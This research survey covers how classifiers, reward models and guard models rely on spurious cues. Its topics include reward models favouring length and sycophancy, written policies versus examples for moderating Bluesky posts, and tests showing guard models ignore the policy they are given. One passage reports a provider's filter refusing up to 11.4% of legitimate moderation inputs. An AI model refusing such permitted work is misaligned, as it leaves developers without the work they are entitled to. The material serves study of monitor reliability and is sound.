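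That ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has many pictures of birds, so the bird features may have come from there. The team therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with an easy digit above a harder picture, much like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got 0% right in the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered the harder feature well when the picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a car or a truck, good recovery required the digit to mismatch the label in some of the original training images, though 1% was enough. Shah's networks may therefore have lacked good vehicle features, but many networks have learned a core feature that their predictions don't use.

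In the team's tests, the method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard benchmarks, and it reached the 70.1% on CivilComments mentioned earlier. On medical data, however, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to the cue.

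Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even the methods that infer the groups from a first model's mistakes were tuned on validation data rich in the rare groups.

### Adding counterfactual examples

Both methods above need real members of the category that lack the cue. *Counterfactual augmentation* creates examples without the cue by editing training cases, for example by moving a cow from grass to sand and keeping the label. It needs no group labels, but a person or program has to propose the cue, make the edit and check that the label is still right.

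Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses what happens when the edits cover only some of the cues and the check sometimes fails. In the paper's linear model, giving every training picture a random background removes all weight from the grass. Suppose a second cue, a fence, appears in 85% of cow pictures and 15% of others, and so has a weight of 1.73. After the edits, a plainly visible cow with neither grass nor fence scores 2.20 − 1.73, or about 0.5, so the classifier labels it a cow. The developer therefore needs to neutralise only enough cues for the core feature to outweigh the rest combined.

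A bad edit changes the animal but keeps the label "cow", which teaches the model to distrust the animal's features. The largest share of bad edits that still leaves every group correct is

δ = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the reliability of the core feature and *R* is the total weight of the remaining cues. With *p* = 0.9 and only the fence remaining, σ(1.73) is 0.85 and δ is about 6%. If the edits cover the fence too, δ rises to 50%. A limit of 6% is easy to exceed, since about 10% of UNMASK's edits may have changed the label.

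The tolerance for bad edits can be much smaller when the core feature and the remaining cues match the label in every genuine training case. In one such simulation by Alavi, a single bad edit among 1,000 cases reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the model had fitted it. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance.

The paper also describes an automatic procedure that identifies possible cues from a classifier's mistakes. When it chose from a library of exact edits, it beat methods that use group labels, both on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two cues. When it generated the edits itself, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

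### Four repairs for reward models

The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added can teach a reward model to penalise a cue that it should ignore. Moya and colleagues avoid this by using *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue, with a coin toss to decide the winner. If *m* is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)]

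which is lowest when *m* is zero. The strength with which a tie pushes the scores together is ½ tanh(*m*/2), or 0.38 for a difference of 2 and 0.05 for a difference of 0.2. A tie whose answers already have equal scores teaches the model nothing. The team therefore trains a model on ordinary comparisons first, and then retrains from the start with only those ties that had the largest differences. (In their language-model tests they train the chatbot directly on comparisons and derive the scores from its answer probabilities, without a separate reward model.)

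Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs but give less weight to those that seem to depend on a cue. Fixed rules alter the formatting, wordiness or stock phrases of the chosen answer, and the current reward model scores the result. The pair's weight in training is

*w* = max(0.1, 1 − *s*)

where *s* is the average change in the chosen answer's lead, plus a penalty if the edit makes it lose. If removing a list cuts the lead from 2.0 to 1.4, the pair keeps a weight of 0.4. The weights have to change as the model learns. When the team calculated them only once, before training, their smaller model did worse on RM-Bench's Hard pairs than with no weights at all (38.5% compared with 41.3%).

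Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure several cues and penalise the reward for correlating with them. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The loss is

−average of log σ(Δ*r* − λ₁*K*) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between reward and cues)

Here Δ*r* is the chosen answer's lead, and *K* is close to 1 if the two answers have similar cues and close to 0 if they don't. The first term requires a larger lead when the cues can't explain the choice. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so this term increases any pair's influence by at most about 10%. The correlation penalty therefore probably accounts for most of the method's effect. Including helpfulness among the cues is odd, since it is surely part of what makes an answer good.

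The fourth method instead tries to give the defining property more influence. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. They train it on four answers to each prompt that share a subject but differ in length and tone, so it learns to rely on the subject. Its error then measures how far an answer strays from the prompt. When they train the reward model, they put more weight on pairs in which the chosen answer is closer to the prompt than the rejected one.

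The test of the decoder used 300 answers that people had preferred, each of which a language model rewrote to be longer or more sycophantic. The decoder had a lower error on the original than on the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, it was right 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The 87.7% therefore measures resistance to padding and flattery rather than the ability to recognise a better answer. Traces of rewriting may also have helped the decoder tell the two versions apart, since only one answer in each pair was a rewrite.

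This experiment also compares more examples with more varied ones. With one answer to each of 20,000 prompts, the decoder scored 79.3%. Quadrupling the number of prompts raised the score to 83.3%, but collecting four answers to each of the original prompts raised it to 87.7%.

| Method | What someone must supply | Test | Without it (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | A measure of each cue | RewardBench average | 84.7 | 87.8 |
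| Lu and colleagues | Several answers per prompt, but no named cue | RewardBench weighted average, 9 billion parameters | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| Liu, Miao and colleagues | Rules that edit each cue | RM-Bench Hard pairs, 4 billion parameters | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Moya and colleagues | An edit that changes the cue | Choice of hotels after the cues reverse | 74.6 (random ties) | 92.1 |

The last row compares 500 selected ties with 500 random ones, so it measures the benefit of selection. The task was to recommend the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the building's age, reliably indicated the better hotel in training but were misleading in the test. On a second task, with emojis as the cue, selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. Both tasks used a model with one billion parameters and cues that the researchers controlled.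 The paper leaves open how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

Ye and colleagues' method reduced the reward's correlation with length, tone and sycophancy to nearly zero on RM-Bench. But their model got 90.6% of the Easy pairs right and only 46.9% of the Hard ones, so many of its choices must still have depended on style, possibly because their list of cues doesn't include formatting, which differs by design in RM-Bench.

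All four papers report gains for their own methods, and none reports an independent replication. The three later papers don't include the earlier ones in their main comparisons. The closest thing to a replication is Lu and colleagues' version of RRM, an older method that adds neutral pairs much like ties. Their version, built on their own data, averaged 84.4% on RewardBench, close to the 84.2% that Ye and colleagues list for RRM with a model of the same size. But it scored almost nine points lower on safety questions than a reward model with ordinary training.

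### Can a repair work if nobody names the cue?

Three of the four methods need someone to name the cue in advance. The decoder doesn't, but it relies on the assumption that a good answer stays close to the prompt. That assumption fails for harmful requests, where the good answer is a refusal, which looks off-topic. On safety questions, the decoder lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger one, even though the team switched it off for the most extreme pairs.

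Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers can't anticipate every cue. Their method splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. Another network tries to predict people's choices from the second part, and training removes from that part whatever allows the network to succeed. They report more accurate reward models that are less sensitive to length and sycophancy. It is unclear, though, why a cue should end up in the second part, because cues predict people's choices in the training data and the method concentrates predictive information in the first part.

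Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that data from several labellers can solve this problem under certain conditions. Each labeller's score must be a weighted sum of the underlying properties, every labeller must respond to all the properties that matter, no cue may influence every labeller, and the labellers' preferences must vary enough. What the labellers have in common is then the quality that the designer wants, whereas a cue they all favoured would be indistinguishable from that quality. Labels from people with different habits could therefore help where more labels from the same people would not, but they are unlikely to remove a liking for lists that nearly all raters share.

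### Does suppressing one cue strengthen another?

The main objection to all these repairs is that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another, as Li and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) repeats the warning and adds that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids known cues. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to suppress several shortcuts at once, still describes the effects of their interaction as unknown.

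Alavi's model offers an explanation. The classifier described earlier has weights of 2.20 for the animal, 2.94 for grass and 1.73 for a fence. A cow on sand beside a fence scores 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.73, or about 1.0, so the classifier finds it. If the developer neutralises only the fence, the score drops to about −0.7 and the classifier misses the cow. The test now shows a larger problem with grass, although the weight on grass is still 2.94, because the fence no longer compensates for the missing grass.

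In this model, neutralising another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. Alavi reports the same pattern in deep networks, both on artificial images and on a version of Waterbirds with two cues. But recall can still fall while worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Before the repair, the classifier found the 85% of plainly visible cows on sand that had a fence beside them, and afterwards it finds none. If the developer had neutralised the grass instead, the classifier would have found every plainly visible cow on sand. It therefore makes sense to neutralise the strongest cue first.

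Real networks may also rely more on the second cue. Removing an easy cue leaves more error signal for other features, and the next feature the network learns could be another cue. Even the guarantee about the worst group doesn't apply to reward models, because a chatbot trained on their scores produces new answers. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made their chatbot more confident and less accurate.

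The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore support the objection to repairs that treat and test only one cue. They don't show that a model always switches to another cue, and Ye and colleagues reduced three correlations together. Leaving a strong cue in place is rarely better, but a developer has to measure the model's reliance on other cues after each repair, preferably on cases that lack several of them.

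### Do larger pretrained models need less repair?

The few direct comparisons disagree on whether larger models gain less from repair. In the tests by Liu, Miao and colleagues, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.8% on the Hard pairs before any repair, almost the same as the 4-billion model after it. The repair then raised the larger model's score by 4.6 points and the smaller model's by 8.7. However, the larger model was also set up to read texts twice as long. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the larger model gained more, with an increase of 3.6 points for 9 billion parameters and 2.1 points for 2 billion.

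Better data may matter more than size. The best model in the first RM-Bench results was a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Its successor, with the same base model, scored over 30 points higher on the Hard pairs. The successor's developers emphasise large-scale curation of preference data by people and AI together. The improvement is much larger than either Hard-pair gain from reweighting, but the comparison isn't controlled, since other parts of the training may also have changed.

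For image classifiers, pretraining seems to make the repair easier but not unnecessary. On ordinary Waterbirds data, the pretrained ResNet-50 got 73.8% right in its worst group, but 93.7% when the background was plain grey. It already had good bird features, which a new last layer could use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still describes the best way to reduce shortcuts as unclear for models pretrained on general data and then adapted to a task. The reward models trained for the four reward-model papers had at most 9 billion parameters, so those papers provide little evidence about the largest models now in use.

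## Does a written definition cover a category better than labelled examples?

The repairs described so far change the labelled examples or how a model learns from them. With a language model, the developer can instead define the category in words and have the model apply the definition to each case. The argument for doing this is that any set of examples fits several rules, and a definition can specify which one the developer means.

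Suppose a developer building a threat detector labels three messages as threats: "I'm going to kill you", "I'll stab him on Friday" and "Somebody should shoot the lot of them". The harmless examples are weather reports. At least four rules fit all these labels but classify new messages differently, such as "Your daughter walks home alone, doesn't she?", a veiled threat sent to a judge before a verdict, and "This heat is killing me".

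| Rule that fits the labels | Veiled threat | Complaint about the heat |
|---|---|---|
| Flag messages with a violent word | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
| Flag messages that express an intent to harm | Found | Passed |
| Flag messages with both | Missed | Passed |
| Flag messages with either | Found | Wrongly flagged |

Adding more threats with violent words would not eliminate any of these rules. If the developer labels the veiled threat as a threat and the complaint as harmless, only the rule about intent still fits. Labelled examples can therefore replace a definition if the developer thinks of the right ones.

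That becomes harder as the number of cues grows. The three threats are also all short and all mention people. Together with the violent word and the intent to harm, that makes four features. A rule could require any one or more of them, which gives 15 possible rules, and all 15 fit the labels. The message about the judge's daughter rules out the eight that require a violent word, leaving seven. Training can end in a shortcut because of this same underspecification.

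The social network Bluesky's label for threats covers posts that promote violence or harm towards others, including threats, incitement and advocacy of harm (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*). This definition doesn't mention violent words or length, so it excludes every rule that depends on them, even rules the developer never considered. In their own tests, Majumdar and colleagues add a note that hyperbole and dark humour without threatening intent don't count, so the complaint about the heat isn't a threat either.

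### The words still need interpreting

Somebody still has to decide whether the remark about the judge's daughter promotes harm. Bluesky's definition is little help here, because the first thing it lists under "threat" is threats. It works only for readers who already recognise veiled threats, since it doesn't explain how to recognise them. A model that has learned to associate the word "threat" with violent words may apply the definition by looking for those words.

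With a definition, coverage therefore depends less on the developer's examples and more on how the model learned the definition's words in training. This can help, since a language model's training data uses the word "threat" in far more settings than any developer could list. But the developer doesn't choose the cases from which the model learned the word, and two models may have learned it differently.

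Majumdar and colleagues gave the same policy of about 3,000 words to Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which both accept text and images. One post suggested that punching Nazis should be a national tradition. Gemma labelled it a threat and cited the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe and cited the protection of provocative political opinions. Qwen labelled a post about wanting to "kill it with fire", where "it" was a government, as a threat and Gemma did not, so the difference isn't simply that one model is stricter.

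The two models usually chose the same label. They cited more similar rules when they agreed on the label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58), though the rules a model cites afterwards may not be what determined its answer. Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least some of these cases are therefore unclear to people too, and no model can get them right by understanding the words better.

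### Teaching people by words or by demonstration

Experiments with people can separate the two problems, because the participants already understand words like "blue" and "square". Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, paired teachers with learners in an online game. The game had eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow, and each kind was worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the values. In each of ten rounds, the learner collected objects, and then the teacher either sent messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learners stated what they thought each kind was worth.

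There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign values to the eight kinds of shape. A learner who sees the teacher collect four good kinds, and infers nothing else, is left with 16 possibilities. A message that only "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" are good leaves only one. The learners who received messages learned more, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule.

Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, a learner who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045), but the pattern resembles neural networks' tendency to rely on simple features.

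In a second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fills from half the teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. These teachers' messages were mostly about positions on the screen, which were of little use in the next round. Teaching by messages became much worse, while demonstration was largely unaffected. Even when the rule was simple, pairs who relied on such messages scored lower than pairs who relied on demonstrations.

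Whether a definition works better than examples thus depends on whether the teacher can name the defining property. A developer who wants to detect threats can probably name it. A developer who can tell good answers from bad ones but can't explain the difference is more like the teachers who saw only positions, and may do better with examples.

The demonstrations in these experiments were not especially good examples. In the second experiment, 75% of them achieved the highest possible score for the round, whether or not that showed the learner anything new. People can do better when they try to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), participants who were showing a task to somebody visited a greater variety of informative places than participants who were just doing it, and they returned to places far more often (an average of 1.38 times, against 0.10). Most training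 data is closer to doing than to showing, since people who write threats, for example, don't choose their words to teach a classifier where the category ends.

Written explanations can also be incomplete. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects but mentioned late or never that another kind was worthless. The study describes demonstration as robust but unspecific, and language as more precise when it succeeds. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that neural networks that had to invent their own means of communication could learn to teach by language or by demonstration, and that each method had strengths and weaknesses.

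### Instructions and examples in older language models

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) directly tested the argument about competing rules in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Each test sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, the label X on "The duck is in the canyon" might mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor location. The test uses six such features, in three pairs.

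In one experiment, people and models saw one example of each label, consistent with two possible rules, and then had to label a third sentence. When the instruction did not name the relevant feature, people were right about half the time, as expected from guessing, except on the negation task. They were right every time on that task, evidently because they assumed that a "not" would matter. When the instruction named the feature, people made no errors on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained with human feedback, came close. The other models did poorly, including one of the same size without that training and smaller ones with it.

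In another experiment, participants received no description but saw up to 20 labelled sentences, one at a time. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has a one in two chance of eliminating the wrong rule. After six sentences, both rules still fit in only about 3% of cases. The two OpenAI models did better than people here, though people may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences. The people and the models all did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which would drop a rule as soon as an example contradicted it.

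The argument from competing rules describes what examples can establish in principle. In practice, a learner may keep using a rule that the examples have ruled out, or adopt the right rule before the examples have ruled out the others. The learner's preference among rules therefore matters as much as which rules are still possible.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured such preferences in two versions of GPT-3. They gave each model a prompt with 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested it on 1,200 cases where the features disagreed. In one test, all the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. Both versions sorted new reviews by sentiment far more often than by subject. On pairs of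 sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to label by cues such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which had been trained to follow instructions, tended to label by whether one sentence entailed the other.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models, either by adding an instruction that named the intended feature or by replacing half the examples with ones that only the intended rule could explain. Which method worked better depended on whether the model had learned to follow instructions. When the aim was the usual task, such as entailment or toxicity, instructions raised use of the intended feature from 59.1% to 71.3% in text-davinci-002, which had learned to follow them, and the new examples raised it to 68.5%. In the original GPT-3, which had not, instructions hardly helped (39.5% to 41.1%), while the new examples raised the figure to 52.4%.

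A harder test is to ask the model to use a feature it would normally ignore. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 used the requested feature instead of entailment in Si and colleagues' tests. A model that always followed the request would score 100%.

| Requested feature | Ambiguous examples only (%) | With an instruction (%) | With half the examples replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
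| Government text or telephone call | 39.5 | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 34.7 | 63.4 | 35.4 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 27.3 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | 35.4 | 51.9 |

An explicit instruction changed little for length and word overlap, and the model still used the entailment rule about half the time or more after eight counterexamples. A definition can therefore fail, as a set of examples can, because the model strongly prefers another rule. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to meaningful words had the largest effect on the choice between government text and fiction, raising the score to 95.5%, but it had no effect for length or overlap.

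### Examples in a prompt and examples in training

Most of the experiments above gave the models *in-context examples*, which are part of the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. The classifiers and reward models in earlier sections learned from training examples, which change the weights. The same examples can have different effects in a prompt than in training.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their test has the same structure as the veiled-threat problem. Suppose a model's examples include threats with violent words and harmless messages with and without them, but no veiled threats, which lack violent words. Intent predicts every label, so a model that has learned this rule will flag a veiled threat.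 A model that compares whole cases will choose each label about half the time, because the veiled threat is equally similar to the open threats, which share its intent, and to the harmless messages that also lack violent words.

Chan and colleagues used artificial inputs with two equally prominent features. Small transformers always followed the rule when they learned the examples through training, but similar networks given the examples in the prompt compared cases and split their answers evenly. A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, given shapes and colours described in words, fell in between. One with 7 billion followed the rule less, and one with 1 billion hardly followed it at all.

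Trained classifiers usually go wrong when the cue is easier to detect than the defining property, or when counterexamples to the cue are rare. In this test the cue was no easier to detect, and the harmless messages with violent words showed that it was unreliable, so the result for training is consistent with what was said earlier about shortcuts.

How well a model learns from a prompt also depends on its earlier training. Chan and colleagues got small transformers to follow rules from the prompt by first training them on sequences that required doing so. Tamkin and colleagues trained the original GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of their tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the two tasks it hadn't seen. Training on prompts without the ambiguity didn't help. Ambiguous prompts in their training data may partly explain why the instruction-following models were better.

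### ModerationBench: written policy and examples compared in 2026

All the language models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Majumdar and colleagues compared written policies and in-context examples on much newer models and a practical task. Their test, *ModerationBench*, consists of four sets of 1,000 posts from Bluesky:

- **Random posts**, drawn from everything on the network. The researchers judged 2.7% of them unsafe.
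- **Moderated posts**, which Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, spread evenly over nine categories such as threats, self-harm and pornography. The researchers judged 83.7% unsafe.
- **Near neighbours**, which resemble the moderated posts but had no label from Bluesky. The researchers judged 34.6% unsafe.
- **Safe posts** from verified organisations, none of which they judged unsafe.

Two of the researchers labelled every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The 34.6% figure shows that Bluesky misses many unsafe posts that resemble ones it has caught, but it doesn't measure the share of all unsafe posts Bluesky misses, because the researchers searched where such posts were likely. On the random posts, Bluesky's service had recall of 0.12 and precision of 1.00. The service assigns six of the nine labels automatically, by fixed thresholds on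 the scores of a commercial image classifier, so a post that scores just below a threshold passes.

The written prompt contained one-sentence definitions of the labels, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the team assembled the detailed rules from other documents. The example-based prompt contained ten past moderation decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The best results came from *prototypical* examples, the posts closest to the average of their label in a numerical representation of text and images.

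ModerationBench's prompts with examples also contained the one-sentence definitions, so it can't show how well examples would work alone. It compares adding examples to those definitions with adding a detailed policy.

A common summary of precision and recall is the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The table compares the full policy with prototypical examples for Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

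| Posts and model | Recall: policy | Recall: examples | Precision: policy | Precision: examples | F1: policy | F1: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Gemma | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Random, Gemini | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random, GPT | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Near neighbours, Gemma | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
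| Near neighbours, Gemini | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Near neighbours, GPT | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

On the moderated posts, all three models had an F1 between 0.91 and 0.93 with either kind of prompt. None of them flagged any safe posts, except GPT, which flagged about 1% when it had examples.

The best results of the two approaches have nearly the same F1 score. Gemini scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's service. Gemma and GPT also had similar F1 scores with both approaches, but the kinds of errors they made differed greatly. With examples, both found more of the unsafe posts but raised more false alarms. A developer who mainly worries about missed members would prefer examples, at least with these two models.

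### How far the numbers can be trusted

The random set contains very few unsafe posts. Majumdar and colleagues give rates of both 2.7% and 2.4%, which imply 27 and 24 unsafe posts, and the recall figures fit 24. If there were 24, Gemma found 16 with the policy and 22 with examples, while its false alarms rose from 22 to 49. The 95% intervals for its recall overlap, at about 47% to 82% with the policy and about 74% to 98% with examples. Gemini's scores of 0.60 and 0.59 differ by one false alarm.

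The labels of these few posts are also uncertain. The two annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they finally labelled unsafe.

The near neighbours give firmer evidence, because about 346 of them are unsafe. With examples, Gemma found roughly 35 more of these unsafe posts and raised about 40 more false alarms. But all the near neighbours resemble posts that Bluesky had already caught, so they can't show whether examples help with members that don't resemble anything in the prompt.

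The prompts also differed in ways that had little to do with definitions and examples. The examples were too long for the open models' prompts, so Gemma made three decisions about each post, one for each group of labels, and the team counted the post as unsafe if any of the three flagged it. If each decision independently flagged 2% of harmless posts, the three together would flag almost 6%. This probably explains some of Gemma's extra flags. But the team seems to have split the prompts only for open models, in which case it wouldn't explain the same pattern in GPT.

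The annotators' labels, used to score the models, may also favour the written policy. The annotators worked from Bluesky's definitions and agreed on additional rules for cases such as figurative violent language, much like the exceptions in the policy prompt. The examples were labelled with Bluesky's own decisions, and the annotators rejected about one in six of those in the moderated set. A model that learned to reproduce Bluesky's decisions perfectly would therefore still have been marked wrong where the annotators disagreed.

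### Why examples produced false alarms

Gemma gave 82.4% of the moderated posts the same label with both prompts. It called 27 posts safe with the policy and unsafe with the examples. The annotators agreed that 22 of these were safe, many of which contained mild insults, swearing or political argument. The examples had helped Gemma identify the other five as unsafe, including a political post full of slurs.

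The choice of examples may account for many of the false alarms. All the safe examples came from verified organisations such as news outlets, government bodies and charities, while the unsafe ones came from Bluesky's general stream of labelled posts. A rule that flags crude or informal posts would fit most of the labels in the hostile categories. The prompt had no harmless posts by ordinary people who swear, which would have served the same purpose as the complaint about the heat. In place of such examples, the detailed policy has a written exception for crude language that isn't an attack on anyone.

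Choosing examples similar to the post under review raised the false-alarm rate. In this version, the prompt contained the ten most similar posts under each label. Averaged over ten models, the false-alarm rate on random posts was 28.7% with these examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 13.6% with prototypical ones. The increase was especially large for the label "rude". Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the similar examples led several models to match superficial words or images. For instance, if a harmless post about football comes with ten rude posts about football, a model may flag it because of the shared subject.

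The one-sentence definitions also caused false alarms, with models flagging far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The exceptions in those rules probably matter most, since a short definition of "rude" leaves it unclear whether swearing at the weather counts.

For most of the open models, written details improved results more consistently than examples did. Qwen3.5, for instance, had an F1 of 0.52 on random posts with the full policy, but flagged 21.8% of them with prototypical examples. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test a prompt combining the full policy with examples, because the examples already took up too much space. A few harmless posts close to the boundary and a few unsafe ones that lack the usual signs would take up much less.

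### Costs

Examples were slower and far more expensive to use than the written policy, partly because many of them contain images. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with prototypical examples than with the full policy. Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost about $41 using the policy and $113 using prototypical examples. With GPT, the cost rose from $63 to $2,001, or from under two cents to about 50 cents a post. Choosing new examples for every post raised the cost to $494 for Gemini and $2,553 for GPT.

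Explicit examples can also trigger a provider's filters. Gemini's interface refused up to 11.4% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained written policies. A developer would have to send those posts to another model or a person.

### A category learned in training can resist a new definition

None of these results show how a classifier would perform after training on many thousands of Bluesky's past decisions, because the examples were only included in the prompt. The closest evidence in ModerationBench concerns Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on labelled examples to detect unsafe prompts and chatbot answers according to Meta's own list of harms.

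On the random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 when given Meta's list, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, had 0.44 when given Bluesky's policy. This gap overstates Llama Guard's weakness because Meta's list describes a different category. When Llama Guard also received Bluesky's policy, its F1 rose to 0.24, but its recall was 0.50, compared with 0.83 for Scout. It still missed many targeted insults and images of nudity that the policy explicitly covers. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that it is hard to override a strong preference with instructions, although Llama Guard is also smaller than Scout and was not built for social media posts, which may contribute to the result.

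Developers can also train a model to apply whichever policy it is given. Shieldstral, a model of this kind in the comparison with 3 billion parameters, found 96% of the unsafe random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general model from the same company with 24 billion parameters.

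## When do models that are given a written definition still rely on cues?

A model can receive a definition and still not apply it. For example, it may recognise that the definition is about hate speech and then use the idea of hate speech it learned in training. Llama Guard seems to have done something like this with Bluesky's policy. Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem, because a sensible policy and the model's learned idea give the same label in most cases.

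A more decisive test is to change the definition, keep the content the same, and check whether the verdict changes when it should. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a policy allowed an organisation to keep certain data for up to 90 days, and the model correctly accepted a request to keep them for 90 days. When the researchers lowered the limit to 30 days, the model still accepted the request. Nothing in the request looks suspicious, so a model can catch this violation only by using the number in the policy.

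Small differences in wording can matter as much as numbers. *AdaGuard* (2026) points out that a failed attempt at an operation violates a ban on attempting it but not a ban on completing it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers on pictures that may be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under a stricter one. Several models recognised the obvious sign of risk, such as nudity, but made the same decision under both policies.

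The test also needs a control that rewords the definition without changing its meaning, since the verdict should then stay the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that language models responded strongly when a policy became stricter or more lenient, but that some also changed their verdicts when the policy was only reworded. Of four models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so a good result with one policy may not hold for others.

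### A test that no single cue can pass

A changed-definition test can have a shortcut of its own. If each case appears once with a strict rule and once with a permissive one, a model can pass by noticing which rule sounds strict, without comparing the rule with the case. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, avoid this by combining two rules with two cases. One such set might look like this:

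| Rule | Data kept for 400 days | Data kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the data within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep the data for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer. A model that ignores the rule gets exactly two of the four combinations right. Random guessing would get all four right in one set out of 16 (6.25%).

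The benchmark contains 200 sets from eight areas of regulation. Sadhu and colleagues used it to test several *guard models*, which are classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. One of them, Latent Policy Guard (LPG), accepts a written policy but got all four combinations right in only 1% of sets. A general language model that had to answer immediately did not get all four right in any set. Both scores are below the 6.25% expected from guessing, as they would be if the models mostly ignored either the rule or the case.

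When the same general model could reason step by step before answering, it got all four right in 74.4% of a sample of 40 sets. The sample is small, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 85%, and the model used more computation. But the result shows that the test is solvable, and that a model can fail to apply a rule to a case even when it is able to.

In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule each case violated with a permissive version and left the other rules unchanged. LPG changed its verdict in 7.1% of cases, although it had identified the relevant rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. A developer who checked only whether the model cited the right rule would have concluded that it was applying the policy.

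This is surprising, because Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, had trained the model on varied policies (lists of rules) to stop it from memorising them. A likely reason is that every unsafe example in the training data came with the rule it violated, and apparently never with a policy that allowed it, so the content alone still predicted the label. Varying the policies removes this shortcut only if the correct label for the same content varies with them.

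### Training on policies that contradict each other

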